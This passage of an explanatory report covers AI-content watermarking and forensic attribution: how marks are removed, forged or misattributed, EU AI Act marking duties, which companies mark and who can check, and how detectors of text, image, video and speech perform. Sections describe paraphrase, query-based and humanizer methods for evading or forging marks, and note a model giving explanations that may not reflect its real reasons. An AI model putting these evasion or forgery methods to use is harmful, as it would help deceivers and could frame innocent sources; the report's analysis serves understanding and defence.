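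None of this contradicts the impossibility theorem, because the code tolerates only a limited share of errors, while the theorem's attacker can keep making changes until nothing of the original is left. Christ and Gunn describe the theorem's lesson more mildly. They say a watermarked model always gives some help to someone who wants unmarked text, because it is easier to produce a random good answer when you already have one.

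### How a mark gets onto the wrong content

A watermark that survives honest edits also survives malicious ones. Suppose Claude writes a correct, watermarked leaflet about a medicine, and someone changes "5 mg" to "50 mg". Nearly all the words are the same, so a detector still finds the mark, and Anthropic appears to be the source of dangerous advice. SynthID-O's mark survived pasted text and logos in Google's tests, so it would presumably survive a false caption too.

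Having a marked model paraphrase someone else's work also puts a real mark on it, as translation does. Sadasivan and colleagues used paraphrase to fool another kind of detector, which stores everything a model writes and searches those records for similar text. A malicious teacher could have the model paraphrase a student's essay, and the detector would then match the student's original to the stored paraphrase. This worked every time in their test.

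A forger can also learn a watermark's pattern. In one experiment, researchers sent a million queries to a small model with a green-list watermark and used the word pairs in its answers to estimate the green lists for 181 common words. A tool then showed human writers which words to choose. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, so the human forgeries almost always scored higher than the model's real output.

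This attack worked on green lists that depended on only one preceding token. textGrain and SynthID-Text use a four-token window, and 181 words can form about a billion four-word contexts, so simple counting would not be enough. The longer window makes a watermark easier to erase by editing but harder to copy. It may not stop a forger who trains a second model to imitate watermarked text, an approach that Sadasivan and colleagues say others have since developed.

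Bulychev and colleagues measured forgery of image watermarks while studying removal. When they put a second watermark over the first using a different method, they could read the new message perfectly. When they used the same method twice, the new message was intact except for a few errors with two of the methods. Whoever marks a picture last can therefore claim to be its source. The forger needs the software that adds the watermark, which researchers often publish but a company can keep private.

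That kind of secrecy doesn't prevent copying. Cao and colleagues warn in their survey of image watermarks that an attacker could extract a valid mark from a legitimate picture and apply it to a harmful one. They treat protection against this as a separate requirement from robustness, since a mark can be hard to remove but easy to forge.

A public detector helps a forger because she can use it to check whether she is getting closer. Suppose it displays the z-score for a green-list watermark. She writes a 200-token text of 20 sentences, tries four wordings of each sentence and keeps the one that scores highest. After about 60 queries, the text would have an average z-score of roughly 4.6, well above the 2.33 needed at a 1% false positive rate, and she would still know nothing about the key. A detector that shows only yes or no reveals less, and the company running it can limit the number of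 queries. If the company publishes the key so that people can run the check themselves, it can no longer limit queries. With a green-list mark, anyone who has the key can also write marked text.

### Resisting both editing and forgery

An ordinary digital signature is hard to forge, but it stops verifying once the text is edited. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, look for a watermark that resists forgery and tolerates some editing. They point out that the usual guarantee against false positives covers only text written by people who have never seen marked text or used the detector. Under their stronger guarantee, even someone who has done both cannot produce text that the detector flags, unless it is close to something the model wrote. "Close" needs a precise definition, such as a maximum share of changed bits.

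One watermarking scheme divides the text into blocks of equal length. For each block, it computes a hash that lets a checker tell whether another block is close to the original. It signs this hash with a private key and hides the hash and signature in the next block. A lightly edited block still passes the check, but a block of unrelated text fails, and a forger cannot sign a new hash for it without the private key.

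The checker can also use the hash to reconstruct the original wording. For the medicine leaflet, this would show that the model had written "5 mg". This is useful because the two versions are close by any simple measure, but one could kill a patient.

The guarantee covers only substitutions. If someone inserts a word at the beginning, every later block shifts and the comparison fails. The guarantee also excludes the last block of the text. The version that lets anyone check for the mark tolerates a smaller share of changes than the version with a secret key. Each block must carry a hash and a signature that together take up a fixed fraction of its length, so the scheme needs long and unpredictable text. Lin and colleagues prove that it works but don't test it on a real model.

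Christ and Gunn offer another compromise, with two detectors for the same text. One uses a secret key and finds the mark even after heavy editing. The other is public and identifies only passages that the model produced, and no feasible computation can forge a passage it would accept. A company could use the secret-key detector to keep its own output out of its training data, and the public one to settle accusations about what its model wrote.

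### Careless use and determined deception

These arguments have little bearing on watermarking when people use AI carelessly or honestly. An employee who pastes a chatbot's answer into a report isn't trying to remove a watermark, and neither is an artist who wants people to know that a picture is synthetic. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks are useful for filtering training data and for making cheating and misinformation harder.

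Watermarks probably cannot stop a determined deceiver. The premises of the impossibility theorem are close to true for the short texts, pictures and recordings that most deceptions need, and measured attacks on images and speech support the same conclusion. A deceiver can also use an unmarked open-weight model, so the theorem matters most when the marked models are clearly better. It implies that a company cannot limit that better quality to people who keep the mark.

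Forgery also weakens a positive result when somebody has a motive to frame the supposed source. Take the detector that flags 80% of texts from the company's model and 1% of other texts, so that a flag is normally 80 times as likely if the model wrote the text. Now suppose the text is an inflammatory statement that somebody published to embarrass the company, and that 5% of such texts from other sources carry a forged mark. The detector then flags about 6% of such texts that the model didn't write, and a flag is only about 13 times as likely if the model wrote the text. A stricter threshold would not solve this, because a good forgery can pass it too.

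## Which outputs are marked and who can check them

Outsiders can find a watermark only if the company whose model produced the content added one and lets them use the detector. European law now requires the mark but is less clear about who may check for it.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers, the companies and other bodies that offer an AI system under their own name. They must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format, and the content must be "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duty also covers companies outside the EU if they sell their system there or people use its output there. Use of the output in the EU that the company could not foresee does not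 trigger the duty on its own.

The duty began on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. A company that fails to comply can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

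The Code of Practice is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in June 2026. Its first section sets out how providers should mark content and make it detectable. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with Article 50(2). According to the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page, companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are equally adequate.

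The Act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. It also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the exemptions in the Commission's guidelines also include captions and other short outputs, source code, translations, and outputs used in a closed loop.

The exemption for translations means a wholly machine-written article can lawfully carry no mark. Someone can have a model that watermarks its output write the article in English, then put it through a translation service that relies on the exemption. Translation destroys the original watermark, and the service doesn't have to add another.

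Some companies mark more than they have to. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, points out that Claude marks text it has only proofread, although grammar correction is the Commission's own example of exempt editing. The exemption doesn't forbid marking, so Anthropic is free to do this, but readers can't infer from a Claude mark that the law required it.

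Social platforms have no duty under the Act to keep the marks. The European Commission only "strongly encourages" services that pass on other people's content to preserve them, so a platform that strips signed metadata from uploads doesn't break Article 50.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect the same day as the EU duty, requires AI providers with at least a million users to offer a public detector, according to Indicator. Since September 2025, China has required AI services to put visible labels on synthetic content and hidden labels in file metadata. The United States has no federal marking rule, according to the think tank CEPA.

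### Whose text carries a mark

| Service | Does it mark text by default? | Who can test for the mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Yes, worldwide | Approved organisations |
| ChatGPT and Codex | In the EU only | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| OpenAI's API | No, but customers can switch it on for some models | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Mistral's Vibe | Yes | Anyone |
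| Mistral's API and Studio | No, but customers can switch it on | Anyone |
| Gemini | Mostly | Google's public portal doesn't accept text |

Anthropic marks the text of every Claude model launched since August 2, including when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It has since begun marking text from older models. Six of these, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. A developer might change them for ordinary reasons and never learn that the mark is missing, and someone who wants unmarked text could change them on purpose.

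OpenAI announced in October that it would mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Rijo reports that the company is "not making text watermarking a global default at launch", because it wants to learn from real use first. If a student in Lyon and a student in Chicago gave ChatGPT the same prompt, only the student in Lyon would therefore get marked text.

Mistral always marks text in Vibe, its assistant, even when Vibe runs another company's model. It leaves marking off in its API because businesses that build on its models may prefer their own scheme. Those that offer their products in the EU may then have to mark the output themselves.

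Google's coverage is the hardest to determine. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported in August that Google already watermarked most of its AI-generated text. Outsiders can't tell which text is unmarked.

### Google's public detector

Images, video and audio are easier for outsiders to check. In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector, a website where anyone who signs in can upload a file. It recognises marks on media from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that support for Apple is due to follow.

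The site returns either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected". For video and audio, it also shows which segments carry the mark. According to the site's own explanation, a positive result can mean that AI only edited the file, so Simons's claim that a SynthID mark almost guarantees that AI generated the file is too strong.

A positive result narrows the source to the companies that use SynthID. Someone could then upload the image to OpenAI's checker, which looks for OpenAI's own marks. If it finds one, the image came from an OpenAI tool. If it doesn't, one of the other companies becomes more likely, although an OpenAI mark could also have been damaged.

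Google states that the site is "not a general AI detector", so "not detected" doesn't mean that a picture is real. Google says the site can also report a mark on unmarked content in very rare cases, but Google publishes no error rates. Google limits the number of checks per day and bans automated bulk checking. It deletes uploads after the check but keeps a digital fingerprint of each for 24 hours.

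Google had marked more than 180 billion items by October, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). On May 19 it had reported more than 100 billion. Taken at face value, the two figures imply about 570 million newly marked items a day. Google also says people make about a million verification requests a day across its products, which is less than one for every 500 new marks. Most marked content will therefore reach its audience without being checked with these tools, unless platforms run them automatically. The 180 billion figure doesn't show what share of AI images are marked, because nobody has published a comparable count of unmarked ones.

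### Finding a detector that works

In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and the voice company ElevenLabs. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

That result came within weeks of the new duties, and two of the 13 have since opened new tools, Google in October and Mistral in December. The failures are still striking, because finding its own company's marks should be a detector's easiest task.

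### The dispute over text detectors

OpenAI and Anthropic do not let the general public use their text detectors. Anthropic accepts applications from organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and schools, and from some businesses that need to check their own output. Scott Aaronson, who once worked at OpenAI and proposed the Gumbel-max watermark, said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

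Aaronson's complaint fits the law's purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines, people should be able to recognise AI content and make informed decisions about it, and a reader can't do that with a mark that only selected organisations can test. Restricted access also favours institutions over individuals. A university could apply for Anthropic's detector and use it against a student who can't repeat the test.

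OpenAI says it keeps its detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, it calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". If a public text detector received a million checks a day, half of them on human writing, a 1% false positive rate would produce 5,000 wrong flags daily, and a 0.1% rate would still produce 500. Some of the wrongly flagged writers would face accusations from people who don't know that detectors make these mistakes.

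Keeping the watermark detector closed doesn't stop such accusations, though. Teachers can already buy detectors that work without a key, and a suspicious teacher who lacks access to a watermark detector will probably use one. Of the three that Epoch AI tested, one wrongly flagged 4% of human passages.

Another argument for restricting access is that forgers could test their attempts on a public detector. Query limits would slow them down but wouldn't stop a patient forger with several accounts. People who only want to remove a mark gain little from testing, since a thorough paraphrase usually removes the mark anyway.

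Companies may also have a commercial reason to be cautious about marking outputs. *OpenAI hesitant to release accurate ChatGPT text detector* (van der Watt, 2024) reports that people in a global survey for OpenAI supported an AI detection tool by four to one, but nearly a third of ChatGPT users in an internal survey said one would put them off. If only one company marks its outputs, it could lose those users to rivals, but a law that binds every provider reduces this risk.

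The case for opening the detectors seems stronger to the extent that companies can make false positives very rare and refuse to judge short passages. Mistral's public page, which opened on December 2, will be a useful test. Users could easily misread its results, because Mistral warns that the page may flag a whole document when a model wrote only part of it.

### Why one detector for everything is difficult

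A reader who doesn't know which chatbot wrote a text would have to try every company's detector, and each attempt is another chance of a false alarm. If three detectors each have a 1% false positive rate and use unrelated keys, about 3% of human-written texts will trigger at least one. With 103 such detectors, one for each organisation that had signed the marking section of the Code by November, about 64% would. Even if each detector's rate were 0.1%, almost 10% of human-written texts would trigger at least one of the 103.

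Many of those organisations have no text model of their own, so the real number of keys is smaller. A combined service could also set a stricter threshold for each key, but it would then miss more marked text. Even so, the calculation shows why the requirement in Article 50(2) that marking be "interoperable" is hard to meet. A study published by the European Commission (2026) defines interoperability for text as the feasibility of a single way to detect marks, whatever the provider or technology.

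Google's portal comes closest to this for images and sound, but only because other companies adopted Google's watermark. The leading text companies instead use different watermarks and separate detectors.

### Open-weight models and missing companies

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a watermark. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to systems covered by Article 50, so a company that builds an image app on such a model has to mark its output. But the duty falls on providers of AI systems, and the European Commission says it doesn't apply to organisations that supply only a model, though they can sign the Code. If a forger runs the model at home, there may be no system provider to mark the fake.

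Text from a self-hosted model can be hard to trace even when the user is honest. A business that runs Mistral's models on its own computers can mark its text, but it has to set up and look after the secret keys itself. Mistral's public page presumably can't read a mark made with a key that only the customer holds, so a reader would need to know which business to ask, which is often what they are trying to find out.

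The Commission's list of Code signatories, updated on November 18, includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It doesn't include Alibaba, DeepSeek, ElevenLabs, xAI (which makes Grok), or the image companies Midjourney and Stability AI. These companies haven't accepted the Code's commitments, so outsiders have to find out separately what each one does. They may still mark their content, because the law binds them in the EU whether or not they sign.

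The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much content carries a mark, because the 103 include the airline Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona, which each count as much as Google. Surveys of the generators are more informative. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) examined widely used image generators and found that only a minority had adequate watermarking. An earlier version of the study appeared in March 2025, well before the duty began, so the study is better evidence of what companies did voluntarily than of what they do now. The August 2026 search for detectors is more recent, but it tested whether outsiders could check for marks and did not measure what share of AI content carries them.

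### Coverage multiplied by survival

The share of fakes that a scheme can catch is roughly

share caught = coverage × survival

Coverage is the share of fakes that carry a mark the checker can test for. Survival is the share of those marks that the detector still finds after any changes to the content.

Suppose a shopping site receives 1,000 AI-written fake reviews of about 150 words each. ChatGPT wrote 450, Gemini 350 and Claude 100, and open-weight models with marking switched off wrote the other 100. These proportions loosely follow a consumer survey in MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?*, in which 50% of people used ChatGPT, around 40% Gemini and roughly 10% Claude. (The survey counts users, many of whom use several chatbots, so it is only a rough guide to who produces what.)

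If Gemini marks everything and all three companies' watermarks perform like OpenAI's, the detector would find 80% of marked reviews that nobody has edited and 17% of those in which someone has changed a quarter of the words.

| Situation | Reviews with a testable mark | Caught if unedited | Caught after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in the EU, site has all three detectors | 900 | 720 | 153 |
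| Written in the US, site has all three detectors | 450 | 360 | about 77 |
| Site has only Anthropic's detector | 100 | 80 | 17 |
| Site has no detector | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the US case, even a perfect watermark that survived every edit would catch only 450 of the 1,000, because OpenAI doesn't mark ChatGPT's text there by default. Doubling the coverage to the European level would raise the share of edited reviews caught from about 8% to 15%. Keeping the US coverage but making the mark survive editing as well as it survives copying would raise that share to 36%.

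The table probably overstates what the site would catch. Its figures are based on the assumption that people who write fake reviews choose chatbots the way everyone else does, but they have a reason to avoid marked ones. If half of those who would have used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the EU switch to an open-weight model, coverage there falls from 90% to 45%.

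## Identifying a model from the traces it leaves

If someone uses an open-weight model with watermarking turned off to write a fake review, the review has no watermark for a shopping site to detect. It may still contain forensic traces, which a model leaves whether or not its developer cooperates. Anyone with enough sample outputs from the model can learn to look for them.

Investigators use traces for three tasks. Detection is the easiest because it requires only some difference between AI output and everything else. In closed-set attribution, the investigator has samples from every model that could be the source and picks the best match. Open-set attribution is the hardest because the source may be a model that nobody has sampled, in which case the investigator has to report that none of the known models fits.

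### Word habits in text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how distinctive language models' habits are. They gave the same prompts to five chatbots from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of new answers, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

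The researchers then altered the text to see what the classifier relied on. When they removed punctuation and shuffled the words, accuracy was still 88.9%, so most of the signal is in which words a model uses and how often. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", and Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Layout also helps identify a model, since accuracy was 73.1% when the researchers replaced every word with "xxx" and kept only the bold type, headings and lists.

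Newer models also have stylistic habits. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models to name the source of a text and explain their answers. The three most accurate models gave similar descriptions of each company's style. In these descriptions, GPT hedges its claims and often uses aphorisms, Claude has a dry wit and puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini uses many intensifiers and clichés.

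### Traces in images, video and speech

Many image generators compute a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it, a step called upsampling. Suppose this step puts a new pixel between each pair of old ones and gives it their average value. Averaging two independent noisy values halves the noise variance, so every second pixel is slightly less noisy than its neighbours. Viewers won't notice the difference, but a Fourier transform, which splits a picture into repeating patterns of different widths, shows a peak at that spacing.

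Real generators learn more complicated ways to enlarge a grid, and these leave different patterns. *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (Ahmad, Zhang and Mao, 2026) cites earlier research which found that such frequency patterns are consistent across one generator's images and differ between generators.

Another test, which Nguyen-Le and colleagues list under reconstruction error, uses a diffusion model. The investigator runs a picture backwards through the model until it becomes noise, then forwards again. The model usually reproduces a generated picture more closely than a photograph, so a small reconstruction error suggests that the picture is synthetic.

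Video adds evidence from change over time. A face-swapping tool that processes each frame separately may draw the edge of a jaw slightly differently each time, which causes a flicker. The movements of the face may also not match the sound. Yet Lisena, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Future-Proofing Deepfake Detection by Integrating Audio, Video, and Text* that most detectors examine frames as separate still images, and that the few methods which use motion have performed better on unfamiliar data.

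Many speech generators first produce a spectrogram, a map of how loud each frequency is at each moment. A program called a vocoder then turns the map into a sound wave. The map usually leaves out the exact timing of the waves at each frequency, so the vocoder has to fill it in, and the way it does this leaves artefacts. Other generators use a neural codec for the last step, which leaves its own artefacts.

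Lisena and colleagues point out that many speech generators share a vocoder, so a detector can partly recognise speech from a generator it has never encountered. But a shared vocoder also makes attribution harder, because its artefacts can't show which of the products using it generated the speech.

### Detecting AI text without a watermark

The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero work in different ways. Pangram is a neural network trained on human and AI writing, and its maker repeatedly retrains it on the human texts that it finds hardest to classify. GPTZero relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

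perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_t)

Here p_t is the probability the model gives to token t, and n is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. AI text tends to have lower perplexity than human text because models produce likely words more often.

Word probabilities alone are no longer enough to detect AI-written text reliably. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested two free detectors that rely on them, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, on passages of 90 to 220 words. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.66 and Binoculars 0.71, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

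The commercial detectors do much better, and they rarely flag human writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test, none of the 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), and none of 306 research abstracts from 2013–2015 in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026). With no errors in about 1,000 texts, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence, although the tests did not all use the same versions of the detectors.

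Desai and colleagues ran a larger test, though one of them works for Pangram. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English and caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given only instructions and the text, also caught 97% and wrongly flagged one human text. A school may therefore not need a specialised detector. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which performed similarly, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, while Pangram cost $376.

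General-purpose models can also explain their verdicts, but the explanations may not give the real reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes wrote that a text must be human because it contained a date that predated modern chatbots. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated texts to 2026, at most four verdicts changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

Detectors are harder to test on recent writing because nobody knows how much AI its authors used. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023–2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. The researchers rightly avoid calling these flags false positives, but they suspect academic vocabulary raises the scores. However, Pangram flagged none of their 74 theology abstracts from 2013–2015. It should have flagged about 20 if theologians' style triggered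 it 26.6% of the time, which suggests that real AI use explains much of the increase.

### AI editing and "mixed" verdicts

Karr and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the older abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%. When Gemini instead wrote new abstracts from the articles, Pangram flagged 97%. Pangram is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to flag an abstract that Gemini wrote as one that Gemini polished.

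The paper describes the first kind of rewriting as a proxy for honest editing, but Gemini was also prompted to make the text sound more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar. The flags are valid evidence that AI changed the wording, but a university makes an error if it treats them as proof that the author didn't do the work.

Pangram and GPTZero can also return a "mixed" verdict for text that seems partly human and partly AI. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both detectors have very low false positive rates if only an "AI" verdict counts as a detection. GPTZero's rate rises about tenfold if an admissions office also counts "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts. A published error rate therefore applies only to people who count verdicts the same way the testers did.

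### Naming one of the known models

Ko and colleagues built an attribution system, ATLAS, by adapting a small language model separately to text from each of five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. To attribute a passage, ATLAS checks which adapted version assigns each token the highest probability, then combines the results while limiting the influence of any one token.

Habits too weak to notice can identify a model's family because their effects multiply across tokens. If one adapted version gives each token a probability 5% higher on average than another does, it makes a 200-token passage 1.05^200, or about 17,000, times as likely. This is strong evidence for the first version's family only if the adapted versions represent their families well.

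Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on the oldest of four versions in each family and tested it on the other three. They also tested it on patents and Stack Exchange answers, neither of which it had seen in training, and changed the instructions given to the generators. They ran Sun and colleagues' method on the same texts.

| What differed from the training texts | ATLAS | Sun and colleagues' method |
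|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Type of text and instructions | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Model version | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Both | 74.3% | 65.3% |

Even the lowest figures are above the 20% expected from guessing, so model families keep some of their traits from one version to the next. But a nearly perfect method can become wrong about one time in six when a company releases a new model. Accuracy fell much less when ATLAS only had to separate AI text from human text, and its AUROC stayed above 0.99 in all four conditions.

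Desai and colleagues asked models to identify the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces without a list of candidates. The texts came from 34 models made by 11 companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from the other eight companies. It could seldom name the exact model. It was right 64% of the time for three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. A model probably has to be public for a while before other models learn its style from their training data.

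Amerini, Barni and colleagues report similarly high scores on known generators of images and speech in *Deepfake Detection, Attribution, and Authentication*. One method first separates real from synthetic images with 98% accuracy, then distinguishes diffusion models from GANs, an older type of generator, with 98% accuracy, and finally identifies the specific generator with 97% to 99% accuracy. If the errors at each step are independent, all three steps are correct about 93% to 95% of the time. The test covered nine GANs and four diffusion models, and the newest of them, such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, date from 2022.

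A method for identifying the model that generated a speech clip had F1 scores of about 0.96 on three datasets. The F1 score combines the share of a method's answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. For video, Ahmad and colleagues identified the method used to make a fake with 95.9% accuracy on FakeAVCeleb, a dataset from 2021. Their system examined 16 frames of a face and four seconds of sound.

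### When the source is not on the list

An ordinary classifier divides 100% of the probability among the models it was trained on, so it attributes every text to one of them, even if another model wrote it. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. A high probability for ChatGPT may therefore mean only that the text is closer to ChatGPT's writing than to that of the other models in the training data.

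Ko and colleagues tested a way to reject texts from unfamiliar models, using a version of ATLAS that covered only GPT, Claude and Gemini. They classed a text as coming from elsewhere if none of the adapted models predicted it better than the original unadapted model did. This test rejected 68% of texts from Falcon3 and 75% from Granite 3.0, two unrelated models. The rest would still have been assigned to the wrong family.

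For seven recent models from Chinese companies, the test rejected at most 0.4% of texts, although none came from the three known families. The system matched 85% of texts from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to Claude. In Desai and colleagues' test, Fable 5.2, which had no fixed list to choose from, correctly named Moonshot for 77% of K2.6 texts. The system's choice of Claude therefore depended heavily on Moonshot not being an option.

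### Distilled and fine-tuned models

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which can pass on the other model's habits as well as its skills. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two models' outputs apart 96.5% of the time before the fine-tuning and 59.8% afterwards, where guessing gives 50%. They also fine-tuned two copies of a third model, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies' outputs apart 98.9% of the time.

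The traces therefore followed the training text more than the original model. If someone fine-tunes Llama on Claude's answers, the traces in the output can reasonably be attributed to either model. Which answer is useful depends on whether the goal is to find the software that produced the output (Llama) or to show whose outputs went into the training (Claude).

Traces can help identify the teacher of a distilled model. Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on six distilled models whose teachers were known, and it matched between 63% and 94% of each model's texts to the right teacher. An investigator with many texts from one model could rely on the majority result, even though ATLAS would often match individual texts to the wrong teacher.

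Distillation can make attributing a single text to a company's model almost worthless as evidence. In Desai and colleagues' test, the three best attributors assigned to Claude at least 89% of the texts from each of two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. An attribution to Claude is therefore at most about 1.1 times as likely for a real Claude text as for one from Kimi K3. Someone who blames Anthropic for an anonymous scam text because it sounds like Claude would have little evidence that Claude, rather than one of these other models, wrote it.

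Anthropic has accused the makers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 of distilling Claude. Distillation could explain the misattributions, but the attributors may also have guessed a familiar company when they didn't recognise a new model. Desai and colleagues think such guesses explain most of the open-weight texts that the attributors took for Claude's. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 seem to be exceptions, because the attributors found Claude's dry wit in their texts and noticed Claude's traits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. That is good evidence that the style changed, but it doesn't show what caused the change.

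### Compression and deliberate rewriting

Upsampling leaves much of its trace in the finest patterns of a picture, which JPEG compression stores least accurately, so compression can hide that a picture was generated. Resizing can make a genuine photograph look generated. A phone that enlarges a photograph by averaging neighbouring pixels creates the same alternation of rough and smooth pixels that a generator might. Detectors can be trained on compressed and resized files, but Amerini and colleagues note that many methods remain weak on kinds of compression absent from their training data.

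Recompressing a video can hide one flicker and introduce another, and a telephone line removes any vocoder artefacts at high frequencies.

Deliberate rewriting can do more damage to these traces. If someone redraws a picture with a second generator, a detector may still recognize it as synthetic but attribute it to the wrong source. Commercial "humanizers" rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through one called Undetectable AI, the detectors Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of them. The researchers did not check whether the abstracts kept their meaning, so some may no longer have been usable.

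Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust to a different humanizer, StealthGPT. Both results can be right, because they concern different tools and different versions of the detector. In Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*, a journalist describes getting Pangram to pass 86% of 588 AI samples he had altered to fool it. So Pangram's resistance to one tool is weak evidence that it will resist another.

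Even a simple prompt can make a model's text harder to detect. When Epoch AI asked models to imitate a particular author, the AI-text detector Pangram missed 1% of the fiction but 25% of the scientific writing, including 48% of the scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scientists share many conventions of style, which may leave less room for a model's own style.

Sun and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but they retrained their classifier on texts rewritten the same way as the ones it was tested on. It could then name the source of 91.4% of texts paraphrased by another model and 91.8% of texts translated into Chinese. An investigator who knows which tool a suspect used, and can run thousands of samples through it, could do the same, but a teacher with one suspicious essay can't.

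### The error rate on the next generator

The best argument for forensic traces is that a detector can look for them in any file. In the earlier example of 1,000 fake reviews written in the United States, 550 had no testable mark, but a trace detector could examine all 1,000. The reviews were about 150 words long, and Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's performance largely held up below 50 words. A trace detector could also check text from companies that ignore the marking rules and text written before the rules existed.

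The most serious problem is that nobody can know a detector's error rate on a generator that doesn't exist yet. A formula gives the false positive rate for some watermarks, but for trace detectors researchers have only past test results. Testing more samples from today's generators reduces uncertainty only about those generators. Under the AUROC limit, traces in text could also fade as models' writing becomes more like human writing.

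Detection of AI text has worked well on new models so far. ATLAS separated AI from human writing almost perfectly when the model versions were new to it, and Desai and colleagues found that detectors' accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on stories that appeared after their training than on older fiction. Attribution is much less stable, as the fall from 99.7% to 84.3% in Ko and colleagues' test shows.

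A more dangerous weakness of video detectors is that they can miss fakes from generators absent from their training data. Ahmad and colleagues' system distinguished real videos from fakes with 99.7% accuracy on FakeAVCeleb. On three other collections, it still recognised real videos reliably but failed to detect fakes from such generators. Because a detector like this produces few false alarms, users may trust it even though the newest fakes pass as genuine.

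### How the four media compare

| Medium | Main traces | Result on known generators | Result on new generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Word choice, phrases, layout | 99.7% among five families | 84.3% for new versions; detection almost unchanged |
| Images | Upsampling patterns, reconstruction error | 97–99% at the last of three steps | Many methods much weaker |
| Video | Flicker, mismatch between face and voice | 95.9% on FakeAVCeleb | Fakes often pass as real |
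| Speech | Vocoder and codec artefacts | F1 scores of about 0.96 | Partial success if the vocoder is shared |

The results on known generators look similar, but the evidence for text is better because researchers have tested text methods on models released in 2026. The image results only cover generators up to 2022, and FakeAVCeleb dates from 2021, so neither shows how well anyone can trace what people make now.

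Although text has the least room for a watermark, it is the medium where traces are most useful today, because a classifier can learn a model's habits from thousands of other texts the model has produced. Text also survives copying intact, and platforms that compress every picture and video don't change the wording of a post.

Images and video probably contain more traces than text does, but ordinary sharing damages those traces. A video still has many frames, and often a soundtrack to compare with the picture. Speech heard over the telephone is the hardest to trace, because the line removes the high frequencies and there is no face to compare with the voice.

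## What forensic phonetics shows about identifying a voice

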